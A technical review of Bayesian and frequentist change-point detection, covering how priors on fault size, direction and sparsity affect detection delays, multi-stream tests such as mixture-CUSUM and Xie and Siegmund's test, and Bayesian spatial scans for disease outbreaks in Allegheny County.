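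Part of this slowness is only caution. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) points out that a larger prior variance also lowers the rate of false positives, and Ross's table bears this out. The frequentist test sounded before the change in 14% of runs, against about 1% for the three Bayesian settings just quoted. Compared at similar rates of false alarms, the methods come much closer together:

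| Method | False alarms | Approximate delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frequentist test | 14% | 10 |
| Gamma(1, 1), c = 0.6 | 11% | 12 |
| Gamma(0.1, 0.1), c = 0.8 | 12% | 11 |
| Gamma(0.1, 0.1), c = 0.4 | 2% | 18 |
| Gamma(0.01, 0.01), c = 0.8 | 2% | 19 |

For this fault, making a proper prior ten times flatter delays detection by about one reading once the alarm level is adjusted to compensate. Adjusting the alarm level cannot compensate for the Jeffreys prior.

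Yang and colleagues calibrated each threshold so that 5% of healthy runs of 2,000 readings gave a false alarm. In their test stream, which shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation after 1,000 healthy readings, multiplying the prior variance by ten raised the average delay from 281 readings to 339. The share of runs with a false alarm or no alarm rose from 5% to 9%. Across the five kinds of change they simulated, including changes of slope and of seasonal pattern, the flatter prior lengthened delays by 16% to 24%. The delays remain longer after calibration because lowering the threshold restores the permitted number of false alarms, but more of those alarms come from checking for large shifts that don't occur.

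The ranking reverses in Ross's other experiment, where the rate jumps from 5 to 10. Gamma(1, 1) puts less than 1% of its weight on rates above 5, and with c = 0.6 the delay was about 104 readings. With the much flatter Gamma(0.01, 0.01), the delay was 84. Ross then tried an informative prior with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. This cut the delay to 18 readings with 2% false alarms, compared with 26 readings and 14% for the frequentist test.

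### Learning the size from the data

Ross says the usual solution is a hierarchical prior, in which the two parameters of the Gamma distribution are also unknown and the typical rates are inferred from the data. Fearnhead and Liu's filter can't use such a prior because it requires the data before and after a change to be independent, so the designer must fix the Gamma parameters beforehand.

Yang and colleagues loosen this restriction by looking for at most one change at a time, so that their prior for the fault can depend on the healthy level. They applied the method to a week of traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, monitoring how many tokens language models generated per coding request in each five-minute interval. They assumed the first day was healthy and used it to set the scale. They gave a change in level a prior variance equal to that of the noise, and a change in the daily cycle a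 standard deviation of half the cycle's size. The monitor reported three changes, 7, 278 and 20 intervals after their estimated starts (the true starts are unknown). The second change, which took about 23 hours to report, was mainly in the daily cycle, and such a change takes much of a day to become visible.

Healthy data can set a sensible scale in this way, but they can't show how large faults usually are, so a single stream that has never failed provides very little information for fitting a hierarchical prior.

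### Faults in the unexpected direction

A prior on direction can fail more completely than a prior on size. In the normal example with t = 1, a designer who is sure that faults push readings upwards might remove the negative half of the prior and double the positive half. Detecting an upward shift of 1 then takes 17 readings instead of 18, but a downward shift of 1 never triggers the alarm, because the Bayes factor shrinks roughly as 0.8/n. If the designer keeps 1% of the prior weight on downward shifts, an upward shift of 1 still takes 17 readings to detect, and a downward shift of 1 takes 26.

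Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, tested something close to this on the times between failures of a process that can break down, recover and break down again. The healthy failure rate is 10. The filter keeps a probability for every combination of when the last change happened and whether the process is now healthy or faulty. With each new reading it takes three steps:

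1. It multiplies each existing probability by the chance that the current state has continued and by how well that state predicted the reading.
2. It adds the possibility that the state has just switched.
3. It rescales everything to sum to 1.

A reference sample of 50 healthy readings defines "healthy", and later readings don't change that definition. Each faulty episode has a new rate drawn from a Gamma prior with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, so the designer expects failures to become about four times as frequent. An alarm sounds when the probability of being healthy falls below 0.485. Ross set this threshold by simulating 1,000 healthy sequences, aiming for one false alarm per 200 readings.

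The filter worked well when the prior was right. In each of 1,000 simulated sequences, the rate rose from 10 to 40 for readings 51 to 100, returned to 10, and rose to 50 for readings 151 to 200. The filter detected the two episodes after an average of 6.6 and 5.7 readings and never missed one. The frequentist test from Ross's earlier paper took 7.7 and 6.3 readings and missed slightly more than 1% of the episodes, but it gave fewer false alarms (0.37 per sequence, compared with 0.54 for the filter).

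Ross then lowered the true rate to 5 in both episodes and kept the prior and the alarm level the same. The filter missed the first episode in 76.9% of sequences and the second in 44.4%. When it did detect the first episode, the average delay was 37 readings out of a possible 50.

Some of this is due to the fault itself. A rate of 5 supplies 0.31 nats per reading, against 0.64 for a rate of 40, so even a monitor designed for it would need about twice as many readings, though that is still only about 13. The prior accounts for the rest, as a rough calculation with a known start and average readings shows. At first the long waits fit "healthy" far better than "rate near 40", and the log Bayes factor drops to about −10 within 15 readings. It rises again as the estimated fault rate comes down towards 5, but it doesn't get back to zero until about 60 readings after the fault starts, and the episodes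 last only 50.

### Gradual faults and contaminated references

Other departures from the assumptions hurt performance less. In one test the rate climbed steadily from 10 to 40 over readings 51 to 100 instead of jumping. The alarm came an average of 22.7 readings after the climb began, compared with 6.6 in the earlier test. Most of that delay came before the rate passed 20, at reading 67. The alarm followed an average of 5.7 readings later, before the rate had reached 30. The filter missed the climb in 0.1% of sequences.

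Ross also contaminated the reference sample by drawing each reading from the faulty rate of 40 with probability 5% or 10%. This moved the estimated healthy rate to 10.5 and 10.8, respectively. The delay for the first episode rose from 6.6 readings to 6.9 and 7.2, and the filter missed nothing. Ross warns against reading this as a general guarantee.

A reference sample that is too small does more harm, because a vague prior on the healthy rate is harmless only when there are enough data to narrow it. With 50 healthy readings, even a very vague prior (mean 1,000, standard deviation 10,000) gave a delay of 6.8 readings. With only five, the delay was 17 readings, the filter missed 19% of first episodes, and the calibration no longer reached its target.

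### Is a narrow prior a defect?

One could object, given the test with a rate of 5, that a detector with an informative prior finds only the faults its designer expected. Ross answers that this is the prior's purpose, since it is part of the design and this one was built to detect deterioration, not improvement. A designer who cares about both should broaden the prior or mix several.

The objection is fairly weak for fault size. Ross moved the centre of the fault prior to 20, 60 and 100, recalibrated the alarm level each time, and got delays of 9.7, 6.4 and 7.8 readings for a true rate of 40. Even the prior centred on 100 added little more than one reading to the delay, although its standard deviation of 10 put the true rate six standard deviations from its centre.

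Ross's answer about direction is convincing if a lower failure rate is good news that calls for no action. It is less convincing if the designer never considered a lower rate, because covering that possibility would barely slow detection of the expected faults. Giving 10% of the prior weight to rates near 5 would set the expected faults back by 0.1 nats, a fraction of one reading. The unexpected ones would start with a penalty of 2.3 nats, or seven to eight readings, instead of usually going unnoticed for the whole episode. A drop in recorded failures also isn't always an improvement, since a logger that has stopped registering some of them would produce the same data.

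## Many data streams with an unknown number affected

The designer of a large system usually does not know which streams a fault will affect or how large it will be in each. Every practical test for such a system relies on an assumption about how many streams are likely to be faulty. In some tests the assumption is an explicit prior over subsets of streams, while in others it is implicit in the choice of a threshold or tuning constant.

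### Prior weights as shifts of the threshold

Suppose the designer knows how a fault would change each stream, but not when it will start or which of the K streams it will affect. The monitor could run one CUSUM, W(A), for each subset A of the streams. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) combines these CUSUMs in two ways, using prior weights p(A) that sum to 1.

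The **mixture-CUSUM** averages over the subsets. It raises the alarm when

sum over all A of p(A) × exp(W(A)) ≥ e^b.

The weighted **generalised likelihood ratio test** uses only the best-fitting subset. It raises the alarm when at least one subset satisfies

W(A) ≥ b − log p(A).

The second test thus adds each subset's prior cost to its threshold, and with the same b the mixture-CUSUM never sounds later.

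As with a single CUSUM, setting b to the logarithm of the desired average run length guarantees that run length. If the fault affects subset A, the worst-case delay is then at most (b − log p(A)) divided by the evidence rate, plus a constant for overshooting the threshold. As false alarms become rarer, the extra delay compared with a CUSUM designed for the true subset stays bounded, which Fellouris and Sokolov call second-order optimality. First-order optimality is weaker because it only requires the ratio of the two delays to approach 1, so their difference may still grow without limit.

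The theorem holds for any positive weights, so it is no basis for choosing them. It holds even for equal weights on all subsets of 100 streams, despite their prior penalty of 69 nats.

With few streams the cost is small. Fellouris and Sokolov simulated five sensors whose readings shift by one standard deviation, with an average run length of about 100,000:

| Faulty sensors | Subset known in advance | Mixture-CUSUM | Generalised likelihood ratio | Sum of local CUSUMs |
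|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Giving equal weight to the 31 possible subsets of faulty sensors can add up to 3.4 nats to the evidence needed for detection. Two faulty sensors together provide one nat per reading, so the mixture-CUSUM should take up to 3.4 readings longer than the test for the known subset. It took 2.8 readings longer. With four faulty sensors, the predicted maximum was 1.7 extra readings and the measured difference was 1.1. Averaging over the subsets gave almost the same delays as maximising over them, once each test had its own threshold.

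Threshold shifts that don't come from a fixed prior can slow detection substantially. Fellouris and Sokolov examined a rule that makes each sensor's threshold proportional to its evidence rate, so that all faults take about equally long to detect. They considered the case where exactly one sensor can fail. In the limit of rare false alarms, the delay for a given sensor is the shortest possible delay multiplied by the ratio of that sensor's evidence rate to the lowest rate of any sensor. If one sensor would shift by 1 and another by 0.5, the larger fault takes four times as long to detect as necessary. Under this rule, the implied prior weight of the larger fault shrinks towards zero as the designer allows fewer false alarms.

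### Avoiding 2^K calculations

Running a CUSUM for every subset is impossible in a large system, because K streams have 2^K − 1 non-empty subsets. For 100 streams that is about 10³⁰.

A separate prior removes most of this work if the streams are independent. Fix a possible start time and let L(k) be the likelihood ratio of stream k since then. If each stream is faulty with probability p, the sum over all subsets equals the product, over the K streams, of

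1 − p + p × L(k).

Multiplying out the product gives one term for every subset of streams, so multiplying 100 factors gives the same result as adding about 10³⁰ terms. The monitor has to repeat the calculation for each possible start time, so practical versions check only recent ones, such as those within the last 200 readings.

A hierarchical prior averages priors with different values of p, so it also takes little compute. The monitor can compute the product for 20 values of p and average the results, which takes 2,000 factors per start time for 100 streams. The log of the average is at most log 20, or about 3 nats, below the log of the largest of the 20 products.

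Tartakovsky (2018), in *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection in Multistream Data*, extends the averaging to everything the designer doesn't know, with separate priors for the start time, the affected subset of streams and the fault size. The amount of computation again grows only polynomially with the number of streams if the streams are independent and each subset's weight is a product of stream weights.

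Yajun Mei proposed a test that needs much less computation, the sum of local CUSUMs. Each stream runs its own CUSUM, and the alarm sounds when the K totals add up to more than a threshold. The test needs only K running totals and no search over start times, but it is only first-order optimal, and it was the slowest practical test at detecting faults in the simulation with five sensors. This is because each stream's CUSUM uses its own most suspicious start time, even though a real fault in this model begins in all affected streams at once, so healthy streams contribute more noise. Separate start times become useful if a fault reaches different streams at different times.

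### The price of unknown fault sizes

So far the fault size in each stream has been known. If each stream can shift by a different unknown amount, the prior has to cover K sizes as well. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for this case. Multiply a test's worst-case delay by the evidence rate, which gives the amount of evidence the test needs. For an average run length g, no test can keep this amount below

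**log g + (K/2) log log g**

for all possible combinations of shifts, apart from a constant. With 100 streams and an average run length of 1,000, the first term is 6.9 nats and the second is about 97.

The second term comes from the penalty for a single unknown shift, which grows as half the logarithm of the number of readings. The number of readings needed for detection grows in proportion to log g, so each of the K streams adds about ½ log log g.

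In *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation*, Wang and Mei (2015) conclude that first-order optimality has little practical meaning when K is in the hundreds. A test can be first-order optimal and still be slow, because the neglected term is at least as large as the first-order term.

The bound is a poor guide to actual delays, however. Taken literally, it asks for 104 nats, or 207 readings at half a nat each. But the omitted constant also depends on K, and it can be large and negative. Suppose all 100 streams shift by 0.1, which supplies half a nat per reading, and the designer gives each stream's shift an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Applying the formula for a single stream to all 100 and averaging over the noise gives an expected log Bayes factor after n readings of

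50 × [0.01n − log(1 + 0.01n)].

This reaches 6.9 nats after about 62 readings. A monitor given every shift in advance would need 14, so not knowing the sizes adds about 48 readings, far fewer than the literal bound suggests.

Under this prior, the evidence depends only on the sum of the squared shifts, so a fault of size 1 in a single stream would also take 62 readings to detect. A monitor whose prior favoured a small number of faulty streams could detect it much sooner. One kind of fault can be detected in fewer than 62 readings only if the prior favours that kind.

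### Xie and Siegmund's assumed fraction

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, favour sparse faults by assuming that each stream is faulty with probability p. Their test works through these steps for every possible start time:

1. For each stream, add up the readings since the start time and divide by the square root of their number. The result, U, has a standard deviation of 1 in a healthy stream. Since the test looks for upward shifts, negative values count as zero.
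2. Compute y = U²/2, which is the log likelihood ratio for the best-fitting shift.
3. Convert y into log(1 − p + p × e^y).
4. Add up the converted values of all streams.

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold for any start time.

The third step contains the belief about sparsity. With p = 0.1, a stream with 1 nat of evidence contributes 0.16 nats, and one with 10 nats contributes 7.7. Strong evidence loses about −log p, here 2.3 nats, and weak evidence nearly vanishes. With p = 1, the conversion leaves y unchanged, so the test becomes the ordinary generalised likelihood ratio test, which adds up the evidence from all streams.

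Healthy streams add a lot of noise when their evidence counts at full strength (p = 1). For a given start time, each healthy stream then contributes 0.25 nats on average, compared with about 0.05 nats when p = 0.1. Across 100 healthy streams, this adds up to 25 nats with p = 1 and about 5 nats with p = 0.1. The threshold has to allow for this noise, so for an average run length of 5,000 it is 53.5 with p = 1 and 19.5 with p = 0.1.

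Xie and Siegmund's approximation for the delay shows how these amounts trade off. Suppose one stream shifts by 1 and p = 0.1. The faulty stream must supply the 19.5 nats of the threshold plus the 2.3 nats lost in the conversion, minus the 5.2 nats from the healthy streams. Small corrections bring the total to 16.2 nats, which takes 32.5 readings, compared with 31.6 in the simulation. With p = 1 nothing is lost in the conversion, but the faulty stream must supply 28.4 nats, which takes 57 readings, compared with 52.3 in the simulation.

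The next table gives simulated delays for 100 streams, with a shift of 1 in each faulty stream and an average run length of about 5,000. The test in the second column uses only the most suspicious stream, which suits a prior that allows exactly one fault.

| Faulty streams | Most suspicious stream only | p = 0.1 | p = 1 | Sum of local CUSUMs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
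| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A moderately wrong p adds little delay. With three faulty streams, the delay was 14.2 readings for the correct p = 0.03 and 14.3 for p = 0.1. With 30 faulty streams, it was 3.2 readings for the correct p = 0.3 and 3.6 for p = 0.1. Xie and Siegmund advise erring on the high side, but p can be set too high. With one faulty stream, p = 1 gives twice the delay of the test that looks only at the most suspicious stream, as the first row of the table shows.

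Fellouris and Sokolov object to reading p as the fraction of faulty streams. If p were that fraction, p = 1 would mean that every stream is faulty, and a stream that looked healthy would be evidence against raising an alarm. In Xie and Siegmund's test, such a stream counts as zero. Fellouris and Sokolov prove that a version of the test with known shift sizes is second-order optimal for every p in the range 0 < p ≤ 1, and they attribute the test's robustness to this. It therefore seems more accurate to think of p as setting how strongly the test filters out weak evidence.

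To cover a wider range of faults, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two tests at once and raising an alarm when either one does. In a simulation with 400 streams, they compared a single test with p = 0.1 to a pair with p = 0.02 and p = 0.33, at the same limit on false alarms. The pair cut the delay from 27.1 readings to 22.9 for two faulty streams with a shift of 1, and from 14.4 to 12.3 for 160 faulty streams with a shift of 0.2. With 40 faulty streams, where p = 0.1 matches the true fraction, the pair was no slower (6.4 readings against 6.5).

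Running the pair of tests together adds little delay because each test only has to halve its rate of false alarms. In the simulations with 100 streams, doubling the average run length from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the thresholds by 0.8 to 1.1 nats, which adds about two readings to the delay for a lone fault of size 1. Xie and Siegmund also tried a weighted sum of the test statistics for different values of p and found that it helped less. Those statistics are logarithms, so a poorly matched p can lower the sum even when another p fits well. The hierarchical prior averages the likelihood ratios instead, so the best-fitting p dominates.

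### Thresholding and shrinkage

Several other tests suppress noise from healthy streams without assuming a particular fraction is affected. Halme and Koivunen describe one by H. P. Chan that gives less weight to a stream's evidence if the apparent shift would be too weak to detect reliably from the data so far. Chan proved that the test's delays are close to the best possible for a wide range of sparsity levels, in the limit of many streams. The OCD test, by Chen, Wang and Samworth, tracks many likelihood ratios at once and sets those that look like noise to zero. It uses several cut-offs in parallel, so it can respond to both sparse and dense faults.

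A different approach estimates the fault as the data arrive. The monitor averages the last w readings of each stream and uses these averages as its fault hypothesis for the next reading. If all w readings come from after the change, the evidence grows on average by

½ × (sum of squared shifts) − K/(2w) nats per reading.

The second term is the loss from estimation errors. With 100 streams, a window of 80 readings and squared shifts that add up to 1, the result is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. It is negative because the errors in the 100 small estimates subtract more than the fault adds.

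Wang and Mei reduce this loss in two ways. For sparse faults, they use hard thresholding, which replaces every estimate below a fixed size with zero. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 removes nearly all the healthy streams, whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.11. A lone fault of size 1 then yields 0.49 nats per reading, almost the full half nat. But if all 100 streams shift by 0.1, the same cut-off removes the fault too. Wang and Mei accept this and assume that each stream either stays healthy or shifts by more than a minimum the designer cares about.

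For dense faults they use linear shrinkage, which moves all the estimates towards a common value by the same proportion. Multiplying every average in the example by 0.44 turns the loss of 0.125 nats per reading into a gain of 0.22. The James-Stein estimator, published in 1961, calculates a suitable factor from the data, so the designer doesn't have to know how large the fault is. With three or more streams, its average squared error is smaller than that of the raw averages, whatever the true shifts are. Halme and Koivunen report that using it in place of the raw averages can shorten the delay for every possible fault in the normal model. If the shifts are all alike, shrinking the estimates all the way to their common average works even better, because the monitor then estimates only one number, as it does with the pooled prior.

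Halme and Koivunen compared six tests on 100 streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or 100 were faulty. They drew the shifts at random and rescaled them so that the fault always supplied half a nat of information per step. All tests had an average run length of about 1,000. With one faulty stream, the tests of Xie and Siegmund, Chan, and Chen, Wang and Samworth were the fastest. As the number of faulty streams grew, their lead shrank and the James-Stein test improved relative to them. The speed of the ordinary generalised likelihood ratio test and the test based on raw averages changed comparatively little, as expected, because their evidence depends only on the total signal. When the fault affected very few or very many streams, a test that matched it was substantially faster than the ordinary likelihood ratio test.

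### Mixing sparse and dense predictions

In *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026) avoid choosing one sparsity level in advance. Their test, PM-CuSum, runs a set of predictors, each of which uses the last w readings to compute a probability density for the next one. The window length w takes seven values, from 2 to 128, to allow for different start times, and each length has a dense and a sparse predictor.

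The dense predictor treats the shifts in all streams as draws from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the window. If the estimated spread is zero, all streams share one shift, as under a pooled prior. The sparse predictor treats each stream as faulty with some probability and uses the probability that best fits the window. It draws the shifts of faulty streams from a Laplace distribution, whose heavy tails allow for a few large faults.

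With each new reading, the test takes three steps:

1. It averages the 14 predicted densities, using the current weights, and divides the result by the density for healthy data. The logarithm of this ratio goes into a running total that restarts from zero if it has turned negative.
2. It multiplies each predictor's weight by the density that the predictor gave to the actual reading, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
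3. It takes a small share of the total weight and redistributes it equally, so that no predictor's weight vanishes.

The last step matters because the best predictor changes over time. Short windows react first to a new fault, and long windows give better estimates later.

Choosing the fault probability that fits best is the empirical Bayes shortcut that Scott and Berger criticised for its unjustified certainty. It does less harm here because an estimate of zero makes the sparse predictor treat all streams as healthy for only one reading. That reading adds no evidence for or against a fault, and the predictor then estimates the probability again.

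The guarantee against false alarms holds however poor the predictions are. For healthy data, the ratio in the first step averages exactly 1 whatever density the predictors produce, as long as they don't use the reading they are predicting. A threshold of log g therefore gives an average run length of at least g. Halme and colleagues prove that the delay in detecting a fault is log g divided by the evidence rate, plus a term that grows no faster than (log log g)². The corresponding term in the known guarantee for a single fixed window grows like the square root of log g. The theorem assumes a fixed number of streams, so it doesn't show how the delay grows with K.

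They tested PM-CuSum on 100 streams, of which 1 to 100 were faulty, with the same total signal in each case and an average run length of 5,000. For sparse faults, PM-CuSum came close to the tests of Chan and of Xie and Siegmund, and with 50 or 100 faulty streams it was faster than the tests designed for sparsity. A version that treated the raw averages as exact did much worse for every number of faulty streams. In a second experiment, where the shifts tended to be positive, PM-CuSum was noticeably faster with all 100 streams faulty than every other test except the ordinary generalised likelihood ratio test. Its delays were longest for intermediate numbers of faulty streams, where neither predictor fits well.

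None of the competing tests knew the true number of faulty streams, so the experiment doesn't measure how much is lost by having to adapt to it. In theory, if the redistributed share is constant, the log evidence can fall only a limited amount below that of the best sequence of predictors chosen in hindsight. Having 14 predictors instead of 7 raises this limit by 0.7 nats, plus 0.8 nats for each switch between predictors. If the best predictor changes four times during a fault, the increase is 3.8 nats, which takes about eight readings to make up at half a nat each. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the limit covers the worst possible data.

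### Weighting streams by rank

*A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Chen, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) uses local statistics that take less computation. For each stream, the monitor sums the likelihood ratios over all possible start times, which gives the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. It then sorts the streams from most to least suspicious, multiplies each statistic by a weight that depends on its rank k, and adds up the results. An earlier test used the rank itself as the weight. Chen and colleagues tried six weightings, from log(1 + k) to k⁴. Steeper weightings emphasize the least suspicious streams more, and these become suspicious only when a fault is widespread.

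They simulated 100 streams with a shift of 0.5 in the faulty ones and an average run length of 1,000. The last column of the table is calculated from the basic law as log g divided by the evidence rate, rounded to at least one reading.

| Faulty streams | log(1 + k) | k | k² | k⁴ | Faulty streams known in advance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 108.0 | 18 |
| 10 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 70.9 | 6 |
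| 30 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 2 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 1 |

No weighting is fastest for every number of faulty streams. The weight k is the fastest or nearly the fastest for up to 20 faulty streams, but it takes 54% longer than k⁴ when all 100 are faulty. When three are faulty, k⁴ takes more than twice as long as the best choice. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with data whose likelihood ratios have no simple formula, where they trained neural networks to provide a substitute for the ratios. Despite the paper's title, the test doesn't yet learn the best weighting from the data. Each weighting stays fixed during a run, and the paper leaves automatic selection to future work. It also proves no bound on the delay.

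The gap to the last column has different causes at the two ends of the table. With three faulty streams, most of the gap is unavoidable because which three are faulty is not known in advance. There are 161,700 possible sets, so the prior adds 12 nats to the evidence needed, which takes 32 readings to gather at 0.375 nats per reading. With all 100 streams faulty, there is only one possible set, yet the best weighting still takes 7.8 readings when one would usually be enough.

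Those lost readings come from adding the local statistics. If all ranks had the same weight, the sum would be proportional to the Bayes factor under the prior that allows exactly one fault. That prior does badly on widespread faults because it never combines evidence from different streams. Unequal weights help, but the statistics are still added, whereas computing the probability of a joint fault requires multiplying them.

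A mixture-CUSUM with the hierarchical prior includes those products. For the same known shift of 0.5, the prior adds a penalty of 4.6 nats when all 100 streams are faulty. Adding the threshold brings the total evidence needed to 11.5 nats, and one reading supplies 12.5 on average. With three faulty streams, the term for the true set alone would trigger the alarm after about 63 readings, and overlapping sets would trigger it sooner. The mixture-CUSUM might therefore be somewhat slower than the best rank weighting on the sparsest faults, but it would detect widespread ones almost immediately.

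## Disease outbreaks: city-wide and neighbourhood hypotheses

When the streams come from places on a map, a fault usually affects neighbouring ones. Health departments rely on this when they search for outbreaks in daily counts, such as the number of people from each ZIP code (a US postal district) who visit an emergency department with a cough. Most of the experiments below use data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its 88 ZIP codes have about 3 × 10²⁶ subsets, and if all were equally likely, the negative log prior probability of each would be 61 nats. The usual approach is to lay a 16 by 16 grid over the county and consider only rectangles of up to 8 by 8 squares. There are 10,000 of these, which reduces the figure to 9.2 nats.

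### How a county total hides a small outbreak

The emergency-department data in Neill (2009), *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, average 34 respiratory patients a day for the whole county, with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose an outbreak raises one neighbourhood's count from two patients a day to seven. The county total would rise from 34 to 39, which is unremarkable because it is less than one standard deviation above the average.

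Counts like these roughly follow a Poisson distribution. If the mean rises from b to qb, each day supplies

b × (q log q − q + 1) nats.

That is 0.35 nats a day for the county total and 3.8 for the neighbourhood count. With a threshold of 6.9 nats, a monitor that adds up the county's evidence from day to day needs about 20 days. A monitor that searches all 10,000 rectangles needs 9.2 more nats but takes only four to five days. Monitoring the county total amounts to using a pooled prior, and it dilutes the outbreak just as averaging a hundred sensors diluted the bias in one of them. The 20-day figure is an underestimate, because real county totals vary more than Poisson counts do.

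### Kulldorff's scan statistic

The standard way to search a map is the spatial scan statistic, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff published in the 1990s. It moves a circular window of varying radius over the map and gives each region the score

F = (C_in/B_in)^C_in × (C_out/B_out)^C_out / (C_all/B_all)^C_all

C is the number of cases and B the expected number, each given for the inside of the region, the outside and the whole map. If the ratio of cases to expected cases is no higher inside than outside, the score is 1. To judge whether the highest score is unusual, the software repeats the search on, say, 999 random maps without an outbreak and counts how many have a higher highest score. The method is a generalised likelihood ratio test over regions and disease rates. All regions face the same threshold, which amounts to giving them equal prior weight.

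Because the score compares a region with the area outside it, the test has no hypothesis for an outbreak that affects the whole county equally. Neill measured the effect of this by adding simulated week-long outbreaks to the emergency-department data, allowing one false alarm a month and counting a missed outbreak as taking seven days to detect. When an outbreak affected all 88 ZIP codes, Kulldorff's statistic detected 35% of cases and took 6.05 days on average. A variant that compares each region with its own expected count detected all of them, in an average of 2.46 days. For outbreaks in one to ten ZIP codes, the averages were closer, at 3.67 days for Kulldorff's statistic and 3.19 for the variant.

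Kulldorff's statistic detected small outbreaks faster than the other method did on sales of fever medicine (3.00 days against 3.87), probably because an error in the county's expected sales affects both sides of its comparison and largely cancels out.

### The Bayesian scan

Neill, Moore and Cooper (2005), in *A Bayesian Spatial Scan Statistic*, keep Kulldorff's hypotheses but average over the disease rates instead of using the best-fitting ones. Under the null hypothesis, the count in each place is Poisson with mean q × b, where b is the expected count there and q is a single rate for the whole county. Under the hypothesis of an outbreak in region S, one rate applies inside S and another outside. Each rate has a Gamma prior with density proportional to q^(α−1) e^(−βq).

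The choice of a Gamma prior makes the average easy to calculate. As a function of q, the probability of C cases where B were expected is proportional to q^C e^(−Bq). Multiplying this by the prior gives another Gamma curve, whose area has a known formula. The probability of the data, averaged over q, is therefore proportional to

**β^α Γ(α + C) / [(β + B)^(α+C) Γ(α)]**

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The omitted factors are the same under every hypothesis and cancel. For the null hypothesis, the monitor applies the formula once to the county's totals. For an outbreak in S, it applies the formula separately inside and outside S and multiplies the results.

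The prior has three parts:

- **Location.** The designer chooses a probability P₁ that there is an outbreak and divides it equally among the regions, so each gets P₁/10,000.
- **Normal rates.** The monitor sets α and β so that the Gamma distribution has the same mean and variance as the ratio of actual to expected cases on past days without an outbreak. A "blind" version skips this step and assumes that the ratio averages 1 and varies only as much as Poisson counts would.
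- **Size of the outbreak.** An outbreak multiplies the mean rate inside the region by m, which is equally likely to be 1, 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 3.

The model has no hypothesis centred on a tenfold rise, but such a rise would still trigger an alarm. In a simple Poisson calculation, the hypothesis that cases have tripled gains nearly two thirds as much evidence as the correct one. Not knowing the location matters more. Suppose a region has 20 cases instead of the expected 10, while the rest of the county has exactly the expected 90. With m = 2, the blind version gives a log Bayes factor of 3.3 nats for an outbreak in that region, far short of the 9.2 nats needed just to offset the region being one of 10,000 candidates.

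(Neill and colleagues call their model hierarchical because the rates have priors of their own. It does not learn how widespread outbreaks tend to be, so it isn't a hierarchical prior in the sense of the earlier sections.)

### Detection delays in Allegheny County

Neill and colleagues tested the scan on a year of respiratory emergency visits and a year of cough and cold medicine sales. The expected count for each ZIP code was its average over the previous 28 days. They added simulated outbreaks to the last nine months, 250 of each artificial type and 100 of each type of simulated anthrax release. They set each method's threshold from its scores on the days without added cases, allowing one false alarm a month.

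The Bayesian scan can raise the alarm when the total probability of an outbreak anywhere is high or when the probability of an outbreak in a single region is high. Each rule can use a learned or a blind prior, which gives four variants. The table shows average days to detection for the two pharmacy outbreaks and for the slowest-growing emergency-department outbreak, which adds one case per affected ZIP code on the first day, two on the second and so on.

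| Method | Emergency visits, slowest outbreak | Pharmacy sales, faster outbreak | Pharmacy sales, slower outbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kulldorff's scan | 6.12 | 3.58 | 5.39 |
| Total probability, learned prior | 5.78 | 3.48 | 5.20 |
| Total probability, blind prior | 5.67 | 4.38 | 6.93 |
| Most probable region, learned prior | 5.04 | 5.46 | 7.59 |
| Most probable region, blind prior | 4.98 | 5.16 | 7.04 |

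In emergency-visit data, the best variant detected the slowest outbreak more than a day earlier than Kulldorff's scan, but gained less on the others. Averaged over all five kinds of emergency-department outbreak, the gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.43 days, depending on the variant. Both methods treat all regions alike, so the gain can't come from better knowledge of where outbreaks occur. It more likely comes from averaging over plausible rates, which keeps a few chance cases in a small region from producing an extreme score.

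The Bayesian scan also runs much faster because it needs no random maps. One day's search took 0.7 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for a straightforward version of Kulldorff's scan with 1,000 random maps.

### When the expected counts are wrong

On pharmacy sales, three of the four Bayesian variants were more than a day slower on average than Kulldorff's scan. The two that used the most probable region also missed between 21% and 37% of the outbreaks. Neill and colleagues blame the expected counts, which were averaged over the previous 28 days and so lagged about two weeks behind seasonal changes in medicine sales.

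By a rough calculation, the average is about 13% too low if sales grow by 1% a day. In Neill's later data, the county sold about 2,400 units of cough and cold medicine a day, so the error would be around 300 units, more than six times the standard deviation of a Poisson count with a mean of 2,400. The null hypothesis then fits badly, and ordinary days produce strong evidence of an outbreak.

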